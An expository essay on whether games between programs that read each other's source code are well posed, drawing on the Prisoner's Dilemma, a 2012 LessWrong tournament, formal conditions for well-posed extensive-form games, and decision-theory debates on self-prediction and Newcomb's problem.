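# Well-Posed Games and Opponents Who Can Read Decision Procedures

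## What is a game, and why would an opponent who reads code raise a doubt?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. Examples include chess, elections, wage bargaining and arms races. Game theorists usually specify the players, what each can do and what each gets in every case, but not how a player chooses. Other players learn about that process only from the player's moves, from past conduct or by inference.

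In a code-reading game this separation doesn't hold, because at least one player's choice can depend on the text of another player's decision procedure, the reasoning or computation that produces the other player's choice. The usual example is a pair of computer programs that can each read the other's source code. It isn't obvious that such a game is well posed, which means roughly that its description fixes exactly one result for every way the players might play it. The question belongs partly to game theory, partly to logic, and partly to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose.

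### One example and its vocabulary

In *Philosophy of Game Theory*, Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen (2010) define a game by its players, the strategies open to each player, the information each player has, and the payoffs. An action is a single move, such as cooperating or defecting. A strategy is a complete plan that says what a player does in every situation that could arise in the game. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, and every profile leads to some consequence, such as money, a victory, or a feeling of guilt. A payoff is a number that expresses how a player values that consequence. By convention, payoffs include everything that might sway a player's choice except the player's beliefs. So someone who cares about the other player's welfare has different payoffs from someone who doesn't, and is formally playing a different game.

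Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it, according to Douglas Hofstadter's column *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1983). In the version used here, each player gets $10 if the other cooperates, plus $1 for defecting, and wants only to get as much money as possible. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

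| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | $10, $10 | $0, $11 |
| Player 1 defects | $11, $0 | $1, $1 |

Game theorists call such a table the normal form of the game. Player 1 earns $1 more by defecting whatever player 2 does, getting $11 instead of $10 if player 2 cooperates and $1 instead of $0 if player 2 defects. One strategy dominates another when it does better against everything the opponent might do. Player 2's payoffs are symmetric, so defection dominates cooperation for both players.

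Randomising doesn't change this. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's ordinary ("pure") strategies. If player 2 cooperates with probability p, player 1 can expect 10p dollars from cooperating and 10p + 1 from defecting.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is one, since a player who switches to cooperating drops from $1 to $0. Mutual cooperation isn't, since either player can gain $1 by defecting. The only equilibrium leaves both players with $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

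The comparison between 10p and 10p + 1 treats p as the same number whichever action player 1 picks. That seems reasonable if player 2 chooses in private. *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* (orthonormal, 2012), by a pseudonymous contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, identifies this kind of assumption as the distinguishing mark of causal decision theory, the standard model of rational choice. A causal decision theorist assumes that everyone else's decisions would stay the same whichever way it decided, so it will defect against an exact copy of itself even if it can prove that the two decisions will be identical. The primer objects that this independence often fails in practice, because people put a lot of effort into predicting one another and then act on their predictions.

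The table suits games in which everyone moves once, without seeing the others' moves. The extensive form represents games that unfold over time as a tree. Each node is a point where a player moves, each branch out of it is an action, and the payoffs are at the tips. A tree can also represent the Prisoner's Dilemma, provided that player 2 can't tell which of player 1's actions led to the current node.

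If player 2 sees player 1's action before moving, player 2 still has two actions but now has four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy player 1, or do the opposite of player 1. The payoffs at the tips of the tree stay the same, but the normal form grows from a two-by-two table to a two-by-four one. Cooperation still isn't an equilibrium outcome. If player 2 copies, player 1 does better by cooperating ($10 against $1). But if player 1 cooperates, player 2 gets $11 by defecting and only $10 by copying, so cooperating and copying do not form an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, player 1 defects and player 2 always defects.

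To be "complete," as the definition requires, a strategy must specify a choice even for situations that the strategy itself avoids. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour. The dieter's strategy has to state whether to buy a bun at the bakery even if it begins with taking the detour. An ordinary plan wouldn't include this, but game theorists need it because they can't assess the detour without knowing what would have happened at the bakery.

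### Decision rules and decision procedures

A strategy says what a player does, and there are many ways to compute the same behaviour. Suppose that player 2, who moves second, is one of these two programs, where `seen` stands for player 1's action and C and D stand for cooperating and defecting:

```
Program A:   return seen

Program B:   if seen == "C": return "C"
             else: return "D"
```

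Both programs copy player 1, so they have the same decision rule, which is the mapping from what a player observes to what the player does. Their decision procedures, the computations that lead to the move, are different. The difference is trivial here, but it could be much larger if, for example, one program looked its answer up in a list and the other proved a theorem. An opponent who only watches moves could not tell A from B, however many rounds they played.

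An opponent who reads source code can tell Program A from Program B, even though both follow the same decision rule. For example, player 1 could be a program that scans player 2's code before moving, defects if it finds the word "if", and cooperates otherwise. It cooperates with Program A, which copies the move, and each gets $10. It defects against Program B, which also copies the move, and each gets $1. The same decision rule therefore earns ten times as much in one wording as in the other. The test is silly, but letting players read code doesn't by itself rule it out.

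orthonormal's primer had already discussed whether a payoff may depend on a procedure in this way, using Newcomb's Problem. In this thought experiment, a clear box contains $1,000, and an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. orthonormal defended the problem as fair because the outcome depends only on which action the predictor's simulation of the agent takes, not on the process behind that action. This defence does not apply to the opponent that punishes the word "if", because that opponent responds to the code itself.

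### The 2012 tournament

Later in March 2012, orthonormal followed the primer with *Decision Theories: A Semi-Formal Analysis, Part I*, which moved the discussion to a deliberately artificial setting. The reader imagines being a programmer who enters a tournament with very large prizes. The programmer submits a program, which plays other programs one-on-one in a series of games that the programmer doesn't know in advance.

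In each game, the two programs choose separately from a list of options. Each has its own source of randomness, so it can use mixed strategies. The payouts depend only on the two outputs. Each program can read the other's source code and the game's code. The programs keep no memory between rounds and can't rewrite themselves.

Other programmers who want prizes of their own submit most of the opponents, but the organisers may add special entries, such as a program that always cooperates or a version of Newcomb's predictor. They may also add exact copies of the programmer's own entry. The programmer doesn't collect what the copies win, and the entry can't tell whether it is the original. Prizes are plentiful, so the programmer aims for the highest expected payout per round and gets no reward for making others lose.

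Each game in this tournament has an ordinary payoff table. One reader who worked through the post used a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of $0, $1, $10 and $11. But the information the programs have before they choose is unusual.

The post considers how an entry might use its opponent's code. A cautious program could ignore the code and play its part of a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma guarantees that it never cooperates while the opponent defects. But ignoring the code can waste an opportunity. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time, but a program that can see that its opponent always throws Rock should throw Paper. A better entry would therefore try to deduce what the opponent will do. No program can correctly deduce the output of every other program, which follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, so an entry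 also needs a fallback for when deduction fails.

The post's first candidate, "naive decision theory", combines these ideas. For each of its possible outputs, the program assumes that it will give that output and tries to deduce the resulting payout from the code of both players and of the game. If it succeeds for every output, it gives the one with the highest payout. Otherwise, it plays a Nash equilibrium strategy. orthonormal argued that this procedure has a serious flaw, which comes from letting a program prove things about its own output, and that the better decision theories avoid the flaw in different ways.

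### The objection

A comment beneath the post took issue with the setting itself. Its writer thought that the game these programs play is ill-posed, while admitting to not being expert enough to say exactly what defines a well-posed game, and to perhaps abusing the term. With no definition to hold it together, the comment runs together three claims that need separate treatment:

- The game is not a closed system. The mechanism by which a player decides how to play should lie outside the game, so that others observe it only indirectly, and access to source code puts it inside.
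- The game is a different one from the game it resembles. Two programs that seem to be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma are really playing a sort of "meta" version of it, and the likeness between the two is superficial.
- No decision procedure is correct in it, since for any procedure someone could write opponents that recognise it and defect against it alone.

It's possible to hold some of these without the others. A reply to the comment accepted that access to source code makes a different game, just as repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma does, but did not treat this as a defect. It pointed out that some real situations are closer to the source-code version than to the classical one, such as a cold war between two powers that each have a network of spies in the other's government.

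The commenter did not think the objection was fatal either. In response to the lack of a correct procedure, the commenter asked why anyone would expect a single strategy to be right against every possible set of opponents. The commenter also granted that ill-posed games can be interesting, and proposed to fix the problem by analysing the game between the programmers instead of the one between their programs. A move in that game is to submit a program, which makes it a program game with the Prisoner's Dilemma as its base game. Each programmer forms a probability distribution over all the programs that the entry might meet, then looks for the entry with the highest expected payout against that distribution. The commenter thought that even naive decision theory works fine at this level.

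Suppose a programmer entering the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma believes that half the field always defects and that the other half consists of the word-scanning programs described earlier, which cooperate with any text that doesn't contain "if". A one-line entry that just returns D gets $1 from the first half and $11 from the second, or $6 on average. An entry that also always defects, but has an "if" somewhere in its text, gets $1 from everybody. The programmer can compare the two like any other pair of bets, treating the program's wording as part of the move.

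The commenter acknowledged two difficulties. The space of possible programs may be infinite, in which case finding the best entry might be impossible and the programmer has to do as well as they can. Choosing a probability distribution is harder still, because the other programmers are forming their own. That choice is therefore part of a game between programmers, with its own Nash equilibria and cooperative strategies. The commenter thought this game was complex but well posed, as long as the programmers can't read each other's minds. If they could, the original problem would recur at their level.

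## What makes a game well posed?

The commenter who called the 2012 tournament ill-posed could not say exactly what a well-posed game is. Two economists had already worked out most of an answer because they wanted to know which games with infinitely many moves make sense, a question unrelated to source code.

*Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) describes non-cooperative game theory as the theory of games with complete rules. "Non-cooperative" here means that the players alone settle the result, not that they are hostile. In cooperative game theory an axiom may rule out wasteful results, and in the standard model of a competitive market an auctioneer tells everyone the prices. A non-cooperative game has no such outside help, so its rules must cover everything that could happen. The paper compares this to a perfect vacuum in physics, which is unrealistic but useful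 as a benchmark.

Rules are complete if they specify who can do what at every point in the game. Anyone can check this one node at a time. Rules are consistent if the players' choices always combine into a definite result. Consistency is a property of the whole game. Complete rules can still be inconsistent, because a full set of instructions for all the moves may lead to no result, or to several, even when each move is clear.

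Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger break consistency down into three conditions:

- **A1:** for every outcome, some strategy profile leads to it.
- **A2:** every strategy profile leads to some outcome.
- **A3:** no strategy profile leads to more than one outcome.

A game that meets all three is well posed, and its outcome map is the rule that assigns a result to each profile. The sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which player 2 sees player 1's action before moving, is an easy case. Each of its eight profiles traces one path through the tree, and together these paths reach all four tips.

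A game in tree form has a normal form, the table with one cell for each profile, exactly when it meets the three conditions. If A2 fails, some cell is empty. If A3 fails, some cell has several entries. If A1 fails, the tree contains a result that appears nowhere in the table. Checking for a Nash equilibrium means comparing a player's payoff in one cell with the payoff they would get by switching strategies, which is impossible if either cell is empty or contains two different payoffs.

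A game with a forgetful player can violate A1. In a story by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, an absent-minded driver is on a road with two identical exits. The first leads to a disaster area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (worth 1). If the driver can't tell the exits apart, the only pure strategies are "exit", which leads to the disaster area, and "continue", which leads to the motel. No pure strategy leads home, even though the tree has a path there. (A driver who tosses a coin at each exit gets home a quarter of the time, but A1 concerns only pure strategies.) Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger exclude this kind of forgetfulness from their definition of a game, so A1 holds automatically and the difficulties are all with A2 and A3.

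### A tree with a hole in the middle

In a finite game it is easy to find the outcome of a profile. Start at the root, make the prescribed move, and repeat until the game ends. This recipe breaks down if there is no next move to go to, so Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use a test that doesn't involve stepping through the game. They treat a node as the set of outcomes that are still possible there, and a choice as the set of outcomes that the player keeps. A profile leads to an outcome if the players never discard it. In symbols, let w be an outcome, s a profile, and sᵢ(x) the choice that player i makes at node x. Then s leads to w if

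w ∈ sᵢ(x) for every node x that contains w and every player i who moves at x.

Their "hole in the middle" example has a single player, who narrows down the numbers from 0 to 1 until one is left. That number is the outcome. In the version below, the number 1/2 is missing from the start, so the player can never end up with it. The tree has three infinite families of moves:

| t | Main moves | Left-hand moves | Right-hand moves |
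|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | (only 1/4: game over) | (only 3/4: game over) |
| 2 | 1/8 to 7/8 | 1/4 to 3/8 | 5/8 to 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 1/4 to 5/12 | 7/12 to 3/4 |
| 4 | 3/16 to 13/16 | 1/4 to 7/16 | 9/16 to 3/4 |
| … | closing in on 1/4 to 3/4 | approaching 1/4 to 1/2 | approaching 1/2 to 3/4 |

At each main move, the player either continues to the next main interval or stops by picking a number that the next interval leaves out. The main intervals shrink towards the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, so a player who always continues keeps every number in that interval through infinitely many moves.

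The side moves come after all of the main moves. Intervals get smaller as the game goes on, so the player goes through the left-hand column from bottom to top: 1/4 to 7/16, then 1/4 to 5/12, then 1/4 to 3/8. But the column has no bottom, so there is no first left-hand move, and likewise no first right-hand move. There is also no move at which the player picks a side, which leaves a gap in the game.

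The strategy "continue at every main move and stop at every side move" has no outcome, which violates A2. Stopping here means picking the end of the interval nearest to 1/2. Continuing at the main moves discards everything below 1/4 and above 3/4. The player picks 3/8 at the move "1/4 to 3/8", but 3/8 can't be the outcome because it also belongs to the earlier move "1/4 to 5/12", where the player has already stopped at 5/12. The outcome can't be 5/12 either, because the player has stopped at 7/16 one move before that. Every candidate on the left and on the right fails because of an earlier stop.

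The strategy "always continue" has the opposite problem. The number 1/4 belongs to every main move and every left-hand move, and continuing keeps it each time, so the strategy leads to 1/4. By the same reasoning it also leads to 3/4, so it has two outcomes, which violates A3.

Small repairs don't help much. If 1/2 is restored as a separate outcome, the stopping strategy leads to 1/2, but "always continue" now leads to 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If a move is added at which the player picks a side, "always continue" no longer has several outcomes, but a player who picks the left and then stops at every left-hand move still gets no result, because there is no first left-hand move.

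Another of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's trees has the same defect in a simpler form. It amounts to a countdown …, 3, 2, 1 with no first number, which the player can either decline to enter or enter and stop at any number. Suppose the player enters and plans to stop at every number. The outcome can't be 10, because the player would already have stopped at 11, and it can't be 11, because the player would already have stopped at 12, and so on. The plan therefore has no outcome, even though it is complete and each step is legal.

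### Why continuous time causes trouble

Countdowns with no first number look artificial, but continuous time has the same feature: there is no first moment after noon. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger consider a player who chooses 0 or 1 at every moment from time zero onwards. The player's strategy is to choose 1 at time zero, and after that to choose 0 if every choice so far has been 1, and 1 otherwise. On a clock that ticks once a second, this produces 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on forever. In continuous time, no record of play fits the strategy:

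- Suppose the player never chooses 0. Then after one second every earlier choice has been 1, so the player should have chosen 0.
- Suppose the player chooses 0 at some point, but only 1 before some positive time t. Then the player should already have chosen 0 at time t/2.
- Suppose the player chooses 0 at times arbitrarily close to zero. Then at every moment after time zero there is already a 0 in the past, so the player should have chosen 1 throughout.

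No other case is possible. As a clock's ticks get shorter, the single 0 moves closer to time zero, where the player has already chosen 1, so in the limit there is no time at which the 0 can occur.

Other strategies have too many outcomes. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, gives a two-player example that can also be set up as a continuous-time Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates as long as nobody has ever defected, and defects otherwise. If time moves in discrete steps, the two cooperate forever. In continuous time they can also cooperate forever, but their strategies are equally consistent with both cooperating up to and including noon and defecting at every moment after it. Up to noon, nobody has defected yet, so both cooperate. At any later moment, both have already defected at some moment between noon and then, so both defect. Every defection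 responds to an earlier one, and there is no first defection. Any other time could replace noon, so this pair of strategies has infinitely many outcomes.

The rules of continuous-time games of this kind are therefore complete but inconsistent. *Trees and extensive forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2008), the published version of the 2005 paper, calls these games a well-defined problem that fails the test of unique outcomes.

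One could try to save such games by restricting what may happen in them. Suppose that only those records of play count in which every action lasts for at least a little while. Then Rapsch points out that "defect at time zero and cooperate at every later moment" has no permitted outcome. Theorists can instead admit only strategies that are regular enough to produce unique outcomes. This works, but it rejects some complete plans even though each choice in them is available at the moment when the player makes it. Rapsch objects that whether a player may do something now then depends on what the player would do later, which goes against the idea that the rules settle the options and the players do the rest. (Requiring programs to halt raises a similar worry.)

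Treating continuous time as the limit of faster and faster clocks can lose information about who reacted to whom. In Rapsch's illustration, Alice stops after one tick, and Bob sees this and stops after two. Alice stops first however short the ticks are. But in the limit both stop at time zero, and the record no longer shows that Bob was responding to Alice.

### Rapsch's definition and the shape of the tree

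Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger did not use the term "well-posed". Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, introduced it for a slightly stricter version of their conditions, which has to hold from every point in the game and not only from the start. Write h for a history, meaning the course of the game so far, and W(h) for the set of outcomes that are still possible after h. A game is well posed if, for every history h:

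1. for every outcome w in W(h), some profile s leads from h to w;
2. every profile s leads from h to some outcome in W(h);
3. no profile s leads from h to more than one outcome.

The outcome map is then Out(s | h), the single outcome to which s leads from h.

Every history has to be included for the same reason that a dieter's strategy has to cover the bakery the dieter avoids. Suppose player 1 defects in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma and player 2's strategy is to copy player 1's move. Player 1 can see that defecting was a mistake only if the profile also has an outcome from the history in which player 1 cooperates.

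Rapsch's framework also allows for chance. A single random draw picks one tree from a forest, and the players may learn about the draw bit by bit. Rapsch proves that such a game is well posed exactly when it is well posed for each possible result of the draw, so chance alone can't make a game ill posed. In a well-posed game, a profile leads to one outcome once the draw is fixed. Before the draw, it normally leads to one probability distribution over outcomes, although this can fail for technical reasons if players have a continuum of actions.

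The main theorem reduces all this to the shape of the tree. A game that satisfies Rapsch's basic requirements on choices is well posed if and only if its tree is up-discrete and regular:

- **Up-discrete:** if you take any path through the tree and select any nodes on it, even infinitely many, one of them comes first.
- **Regular:** for every node except the root, the nodes before it close in on one definite node. Usually this is the node's immediate predecessor. If a node follows an infinite run of moves that has no last member, the run has to close in on that node and no other.

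The hole in the middle isn't up-discrete, because there is no first left-hand move. If 1/2 is an outcome, the tree isn't regular either. The node for 1/2, the left-hand moves, and the right-hand moves all come after every main move, and the main moves don't single out any one of them.

Most games that people study are well posed. Every finite tree is, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger list infinitely repeated games and open-ended bargaining among the infinite games that meet their conditions. Even a game in which the players talk for infinitely many rounds and then act is well posed, because any selection of its stages has a first member. *Large extensive form games* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2013) later described a simpler class of games, meant to be general enough for applications, in which every profile leads to exactly one outcome. Its distinguishing feature is that each move has an immediate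 predecessor.

The two conditions in Rapsch's theorem concern only the tree, not who moves at each node or what that player knows about earlier moves. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has the same tree whether or not player 2 sees player 1's action. Giving a player more information about earlier moves therefore can't make a well-posed game ill-posed. But a tree also orders the moves, so players can respond only to earlier ones. If two programs in a code-reading game each wait for the other's output, their moves have no such order.

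Rapsch's dissertation gives an even simpler test for games in which an outcome is a record of actions over time. Such a game is well posed if and only if the times at which somebody can act are well-ordered, which means that any selection of them has an earliest member. Moves at one minute, half a minute, a quarter of a minute and so on before noon, followed by a move at noon, pass this test, but the same sequence after noon fails because it has no earliest move. In 2024 Rapsch had described well-ordered time as sufficient but not necessary, citing a continuous-time model in which players must commit to a short period of inaction after each move. The dissertation argues that this model is outside the class of games the test covers, because it includes periods when nobody has a choice to make.

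### A well-posed game may have no solution

A game is well posed if its rules determine what would happen for each way the players could play, even if they leave the players with no good way to play. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they don't. Each of the four profiles has one definite result, so the game is well posed. But it has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whoever loses would rather have shown the other side.

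Matching pennies has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Rapsch analyses a variant in which a hidden random draw decides whether matching wins or loses. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance that the second player wins by showing the opposite side and a 1/4 chance that they win by showing the same side, with the loser paying the winner $1. If neither player sees the other's penny, the only equilibrium is for both to show each side half of the time, and neither gains on average. If the second player sees the first player's penny, they always show the opposite side and win 50 cents per round on average. Seeing the penny gives the second player a large advantage but leaves the game as well posed as before.

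Some well-posed games have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $1, with no prize for a tie. Every pair of numbers has a definite result. Yet any number loses to a higher one, and randomising doesn't help. Whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

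Some people use the word "game" more strictly. Rapsch mentions, without taking a side, the view that a real game should have exactly one equilibrium. On that view, a model with several equilibria can't explain why the players reach one rather than another. The commenter complains that no decision procedure is correct against all opponents. On the definition used here, that complaint is about solutions, and it would not make a game ill-posed even if it were true.

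Mathematicians also use "well posed" in two other senses, both of which concern solutions. Jacques Hadamard, writing about the equations of physics, required that a solution exist, be unique, and be stable, so that a small change in the data makes only a small change in the solution. A code-reading game can easily fail the stability requirement. Against the opponent that scans for the word "if", two letters in a program can determine whether the payoff is $10 or $1. Andrey Tikhonov's version comes from optimisation theory. Applied to games, it requires a single equilibrium to which all approximate equilibria converge. The simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement. A player who cooperates with probability q could gain q dollars by always defecting, so if nobody can gain more than a cent by switching, nobody cooperates more than 1% of the time. The number-naming game fails because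 it has no equilibrium. The commenter's objection was instead about whether the game itself makes sense.

### A checklist

Some games come without a tree, as a set of strategies for each player and a rule for the results. For these, A1 is no obstacle, because one can simply delete any outcome that no profile produces. That leaves four questions:

1. **Are the strategy sets defined?** Each player needs a definite set of complete plans, and whether a plan is allowed can't depend on what the other players end up choosing.
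2. **Does every profile have an outcome?** This includes foolish and unlikely combinations. The plan to stop at every number of an endless countdown fails here.
3. **Does every profile have only one outcome?** The continuous-time players who defect only after a defection fail here.
4. **Does anything other than the profile and chance affect the outcome?** If the same profile could end differently with the same random draws, the description has left something out. The opponent that scans for "if" fails here as long as a strategy is just a decision rule, because Programs A and B follow the same rule and earn different amounts.

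## Why should a player's way of choosing stand outside the game?

The definition of a well-posed game does not require a player's decision mechanism to lie outside the game. The commenter who objected to the 2012 tournament therefore needs another reason for that requirement, and at least three arguments from decision theory might provide one.

### Acts, states and beliefs

The best-known model of rational choice is Leonard Savage's. It separates acts, states of the world (the relevant circumstances that the agent doesn't control) and consequences. An act and a state together determine exactly one consequence. The agent has a single probability distribution P over the states and rates an act f by its expected utility,

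U(f) = Σ P(w) × V(f(w)),

where the sum runs over all states w, f(w) is the consequence of f in state w, and V is the value of that consequence. P is the same for every act, which makes sense only if the agent's act has no influence on which state obtains. The comparison of 10p with 10p + 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma has this form, with player 2's action as the state.

This gives an argument against letting opponents read code:

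1. A player rates all of their acts with one probability distribution over states.
2. That makes sense only if the state doesn't depend on the act.
3. The other players' actions are part of the state.
4. So the other players' actions must not depend on the player's act, or on anything that changes along with it, such as the code behind it.

Savage had doubts about premise 1. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) quotes him asking whether it is "good, or even possible" to insist that acts don't influence events. Someone who decides to fly, for example, can't have a car crash on the way. Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn, which allows events to depend on acts by giving the agent a separate probability distribution for each act. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will cooperate with probability 0.9 if player 1 cooperates, and with probability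 0.2 if player 1 defects. Then cooperating is worth $9 on average and defecting is worth $3.

A modeller can also keep premise 1 and redraw the line between acts and states. For a programmer entering the tournament, the act is to submit a program and the state is the opponent's source code, which stays the same however the programmer edits the entry. The opponent's response is part of the consequence. Spohn considers a general trick of this kind, in which a state is a long list of facts of the form "if I did this, that would happen", and finds it unnatural. But an opponent's program amounts to such a list, written out in advance. Act–state independence is therefore a rule about what to count as an act, and it doesn't exclude opponents who read code.

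One might also require an agent's preferences, beliefs and feasible options to stay separate. The fox in Aesop's fable breaks this rule when it decides that the grapes it can't reach must be sour. Applied to code-reading, the argument would go like this:

1. A rational player's beliefs don't depend on the player's preferences.
2. A player's preferences are part of the player's decision procedure.
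3. If an opponent reads the procedure, then what the player should believe about the opponent's action depends on those preferences.
4. So an opponent who reads the procedure breaks the separation.

But premise 1 is plausible only as a ban on wishful thinking. A person with a reputation for spite can rationally expect others to be wary. That belief depends on what the person wants, but only because the preference affects how other people behave. Code-reading does make the theorist's work harder, though. In an ordinary game, the theorist can change a player's payoffs and ask what that player would do if the opponent behaved as before. If the opponent reads a program that contains those payoffs, changing them may also change the opponent's behaviour.

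### Can a player predict their own choice?

Spohn's 1977 paper is better known for a stricter principle, that a decision model must not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. Spohn thinks such probabilities would be useless, since the agent picks the act they like best however probable it is. Bets wouldn't reveal them either. The odds at which a person will bet on rain reveal how probable they think it is. But someone who can bet on their own act looks only at the possible gain, and if it is large enough to make the act worth doing, they take the bet and do it.

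People say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn reads this as a prediction about circumstances, such as warm weather, a new fashion or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing them. Once the person has to decide whether to wear shorts, the remark is out of place.

The ban spreads to everything that depends on the act. Let H stand for "player 1 cooperates" and A for "player 2 cooperates". The probability calculus gives

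P(H) = [P(A) − P(A | not H)] / [P(A | H) − P(A | not H)].

If player 1 accepts the earlier figures of 0.9 and 0.2 and also thinks player 2 will cooperate with an overall probability of 0.55, then P(H) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. Player 1 has therefore predicted their own choice, perhaps without noticing.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same ban through a longer argument. Suppose player 1 prefers to defect and is offered a ticket that pays $5 if player 1 defects. Player 1 can now combine either action with buying or refusing the ticket. At any price up to $5, buying the ticket and defecting is at least as good as every other combination. If willingness to pay measures probability, player 1 must be certain of defecting. But Levi holds that an option is available only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. Cooperation is then unavailable, so the advice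 to defect rules nothing out. Since a theory of rational choice should sometimes rule out an available option, Levi concludes that these probabilities are useless for deliberation and that deliberating agents should not assign them, though he doesn't call them incoherent.

In *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, Gilboa draws a similar lesson from the claim that rational and identical players should cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether or not one accepts this claim, Gilboa thinks it points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision, and that formal models should avoid assuming that agents know their own choices. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) derives the bans of Levi and Spohn from a general principle against circularity in choices, similar to the principles that Bertrand Russell and others adopted in response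 to the logical paradoxes.

How would one get from here to a claim about games? Probably as follows:

1. A deliberating player should not assign probabilities to their own options.
2. A player needs an overall probability for what the other player will do.
3. If the other player's action depends on the player's choice, this probability brings with it a probability for the player's own options.
4. So the other player's action must not depend on the player's choice.

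Critics have concentrated on premise 1. Premise 2 looks at least as doubtful. 

In Fishburn's model, which Spohn prefers, player 1 uses the figures 0.9 and 0.2 and never needs the 0.55. So one can accept everything Spohn and Levi say about self-prediction and still allow the other player's action to depend on one's choice.

### The defenders of self-prediction

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, denies both assumptions behind premise 1, that probabilities have to match betting rates and that probabilities for one's own acts have no use. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rate for their own options, because being offered a bet gives them a new reason to act. But this only shows that bets sometimes fail to measure belief. In principle, a bet could still measure an agent's belief about their own act if the agent committed to it with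 no idea which side they would have to take, because the commitment would then give them no reason to act either way.

Predicting one's own choice can be useful, because an agent who thinks they are unlikely to choose some unattractive option can save time by not thinking about it much. Rabinowicz also points out that someone who had good grounds yesterday for predicting today's choice still has them when they begin to deliberate.

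The two also disagree about the ticket. Rabinowicz objects that a player may want to buy the ticket and defect without wanting to buy the ticket considered on its own. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but won't want to accelerate if there is some doubt about the swerving. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt, since the player controls the whole combination. If the player doesn't control it, the player is predicting rather than deliberating.

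James Joyce agrees that these probabilities have no place in rating acts, but denies that agents can therefore do without them. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he also rejects Levi's way of measuring belief. Liu and Price (2019) describe Joyce's alternative in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. An agent's confidence in "I will decide to do A" rises and falls as A looks better or worse, and the agent has decided once it reaches certainty. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent can adopt them without contradicting the evidence. In Joyce's view, a deliberating agent may therefore ignore evidence about what they are likely to do.

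Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects premise 1 altogether. It rebuts arguments for the ban that appeal to agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory, and suggests several ways to use probabilities for one's own options. According to Vavova, Hájek also thinks the ban conflicts with mainstream epistemology. A reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts that some arguments for the ban are bad but says Hájek overlooks the best one.

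Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by choices between gambles, treated an intention as something other than a belief, while Joyce treats it as partly a belief. Both agree that a deliberating agent makes it true that they will act in a certain way, rather than discovering it as an observer would.

None of this has much bearing on opponents. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes neuroscientists who can control your thoughts through a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. It uses the case to argue that predicting and deciding remain distinct even when both concern your own future. If so, a player may have to treat their own choice differently from everyone else's. But Levi allows agents to predict other people's choices, and even their own later ones. A ban on self-prediction might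 limit what a program can do with its own code, but it gives no reason to hide that code from an opponent.

### Newcomb's problem as a test case

Newcomb's problem has a clear box and an opaque one, and a predictor responds to the agent's choice before the agent makes it. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of earlier cases.

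A causal decision theorist reasons that the box is already full or empty. If q is the probability that it's full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. This is the same comparison as 10p with 10p + 1, with larger prizes. An evidential decision theorist, who rates an act by what it would indicate about the world, uses a different q for each act. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

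Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. The evidential calculation needs the probability of each prediction given the agent's choice. Levi takes the description to supply the reverse, the probability of each choice given the prediction. Getting from one to the other requires knowing how often the predictor expects one-boxing. Here is how much this matters if 99% of predictions of each kind turn out to be right:

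| How often the predictor expects one-boxing | Chance that a one-boxer finds the box full | Overall probability of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | about 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.1% | about 1% |

In the last row, even the evidential calculation favours taking both boxes. Each row also includes a probability for the agent's own choice, and Levi forbids such probabilities.

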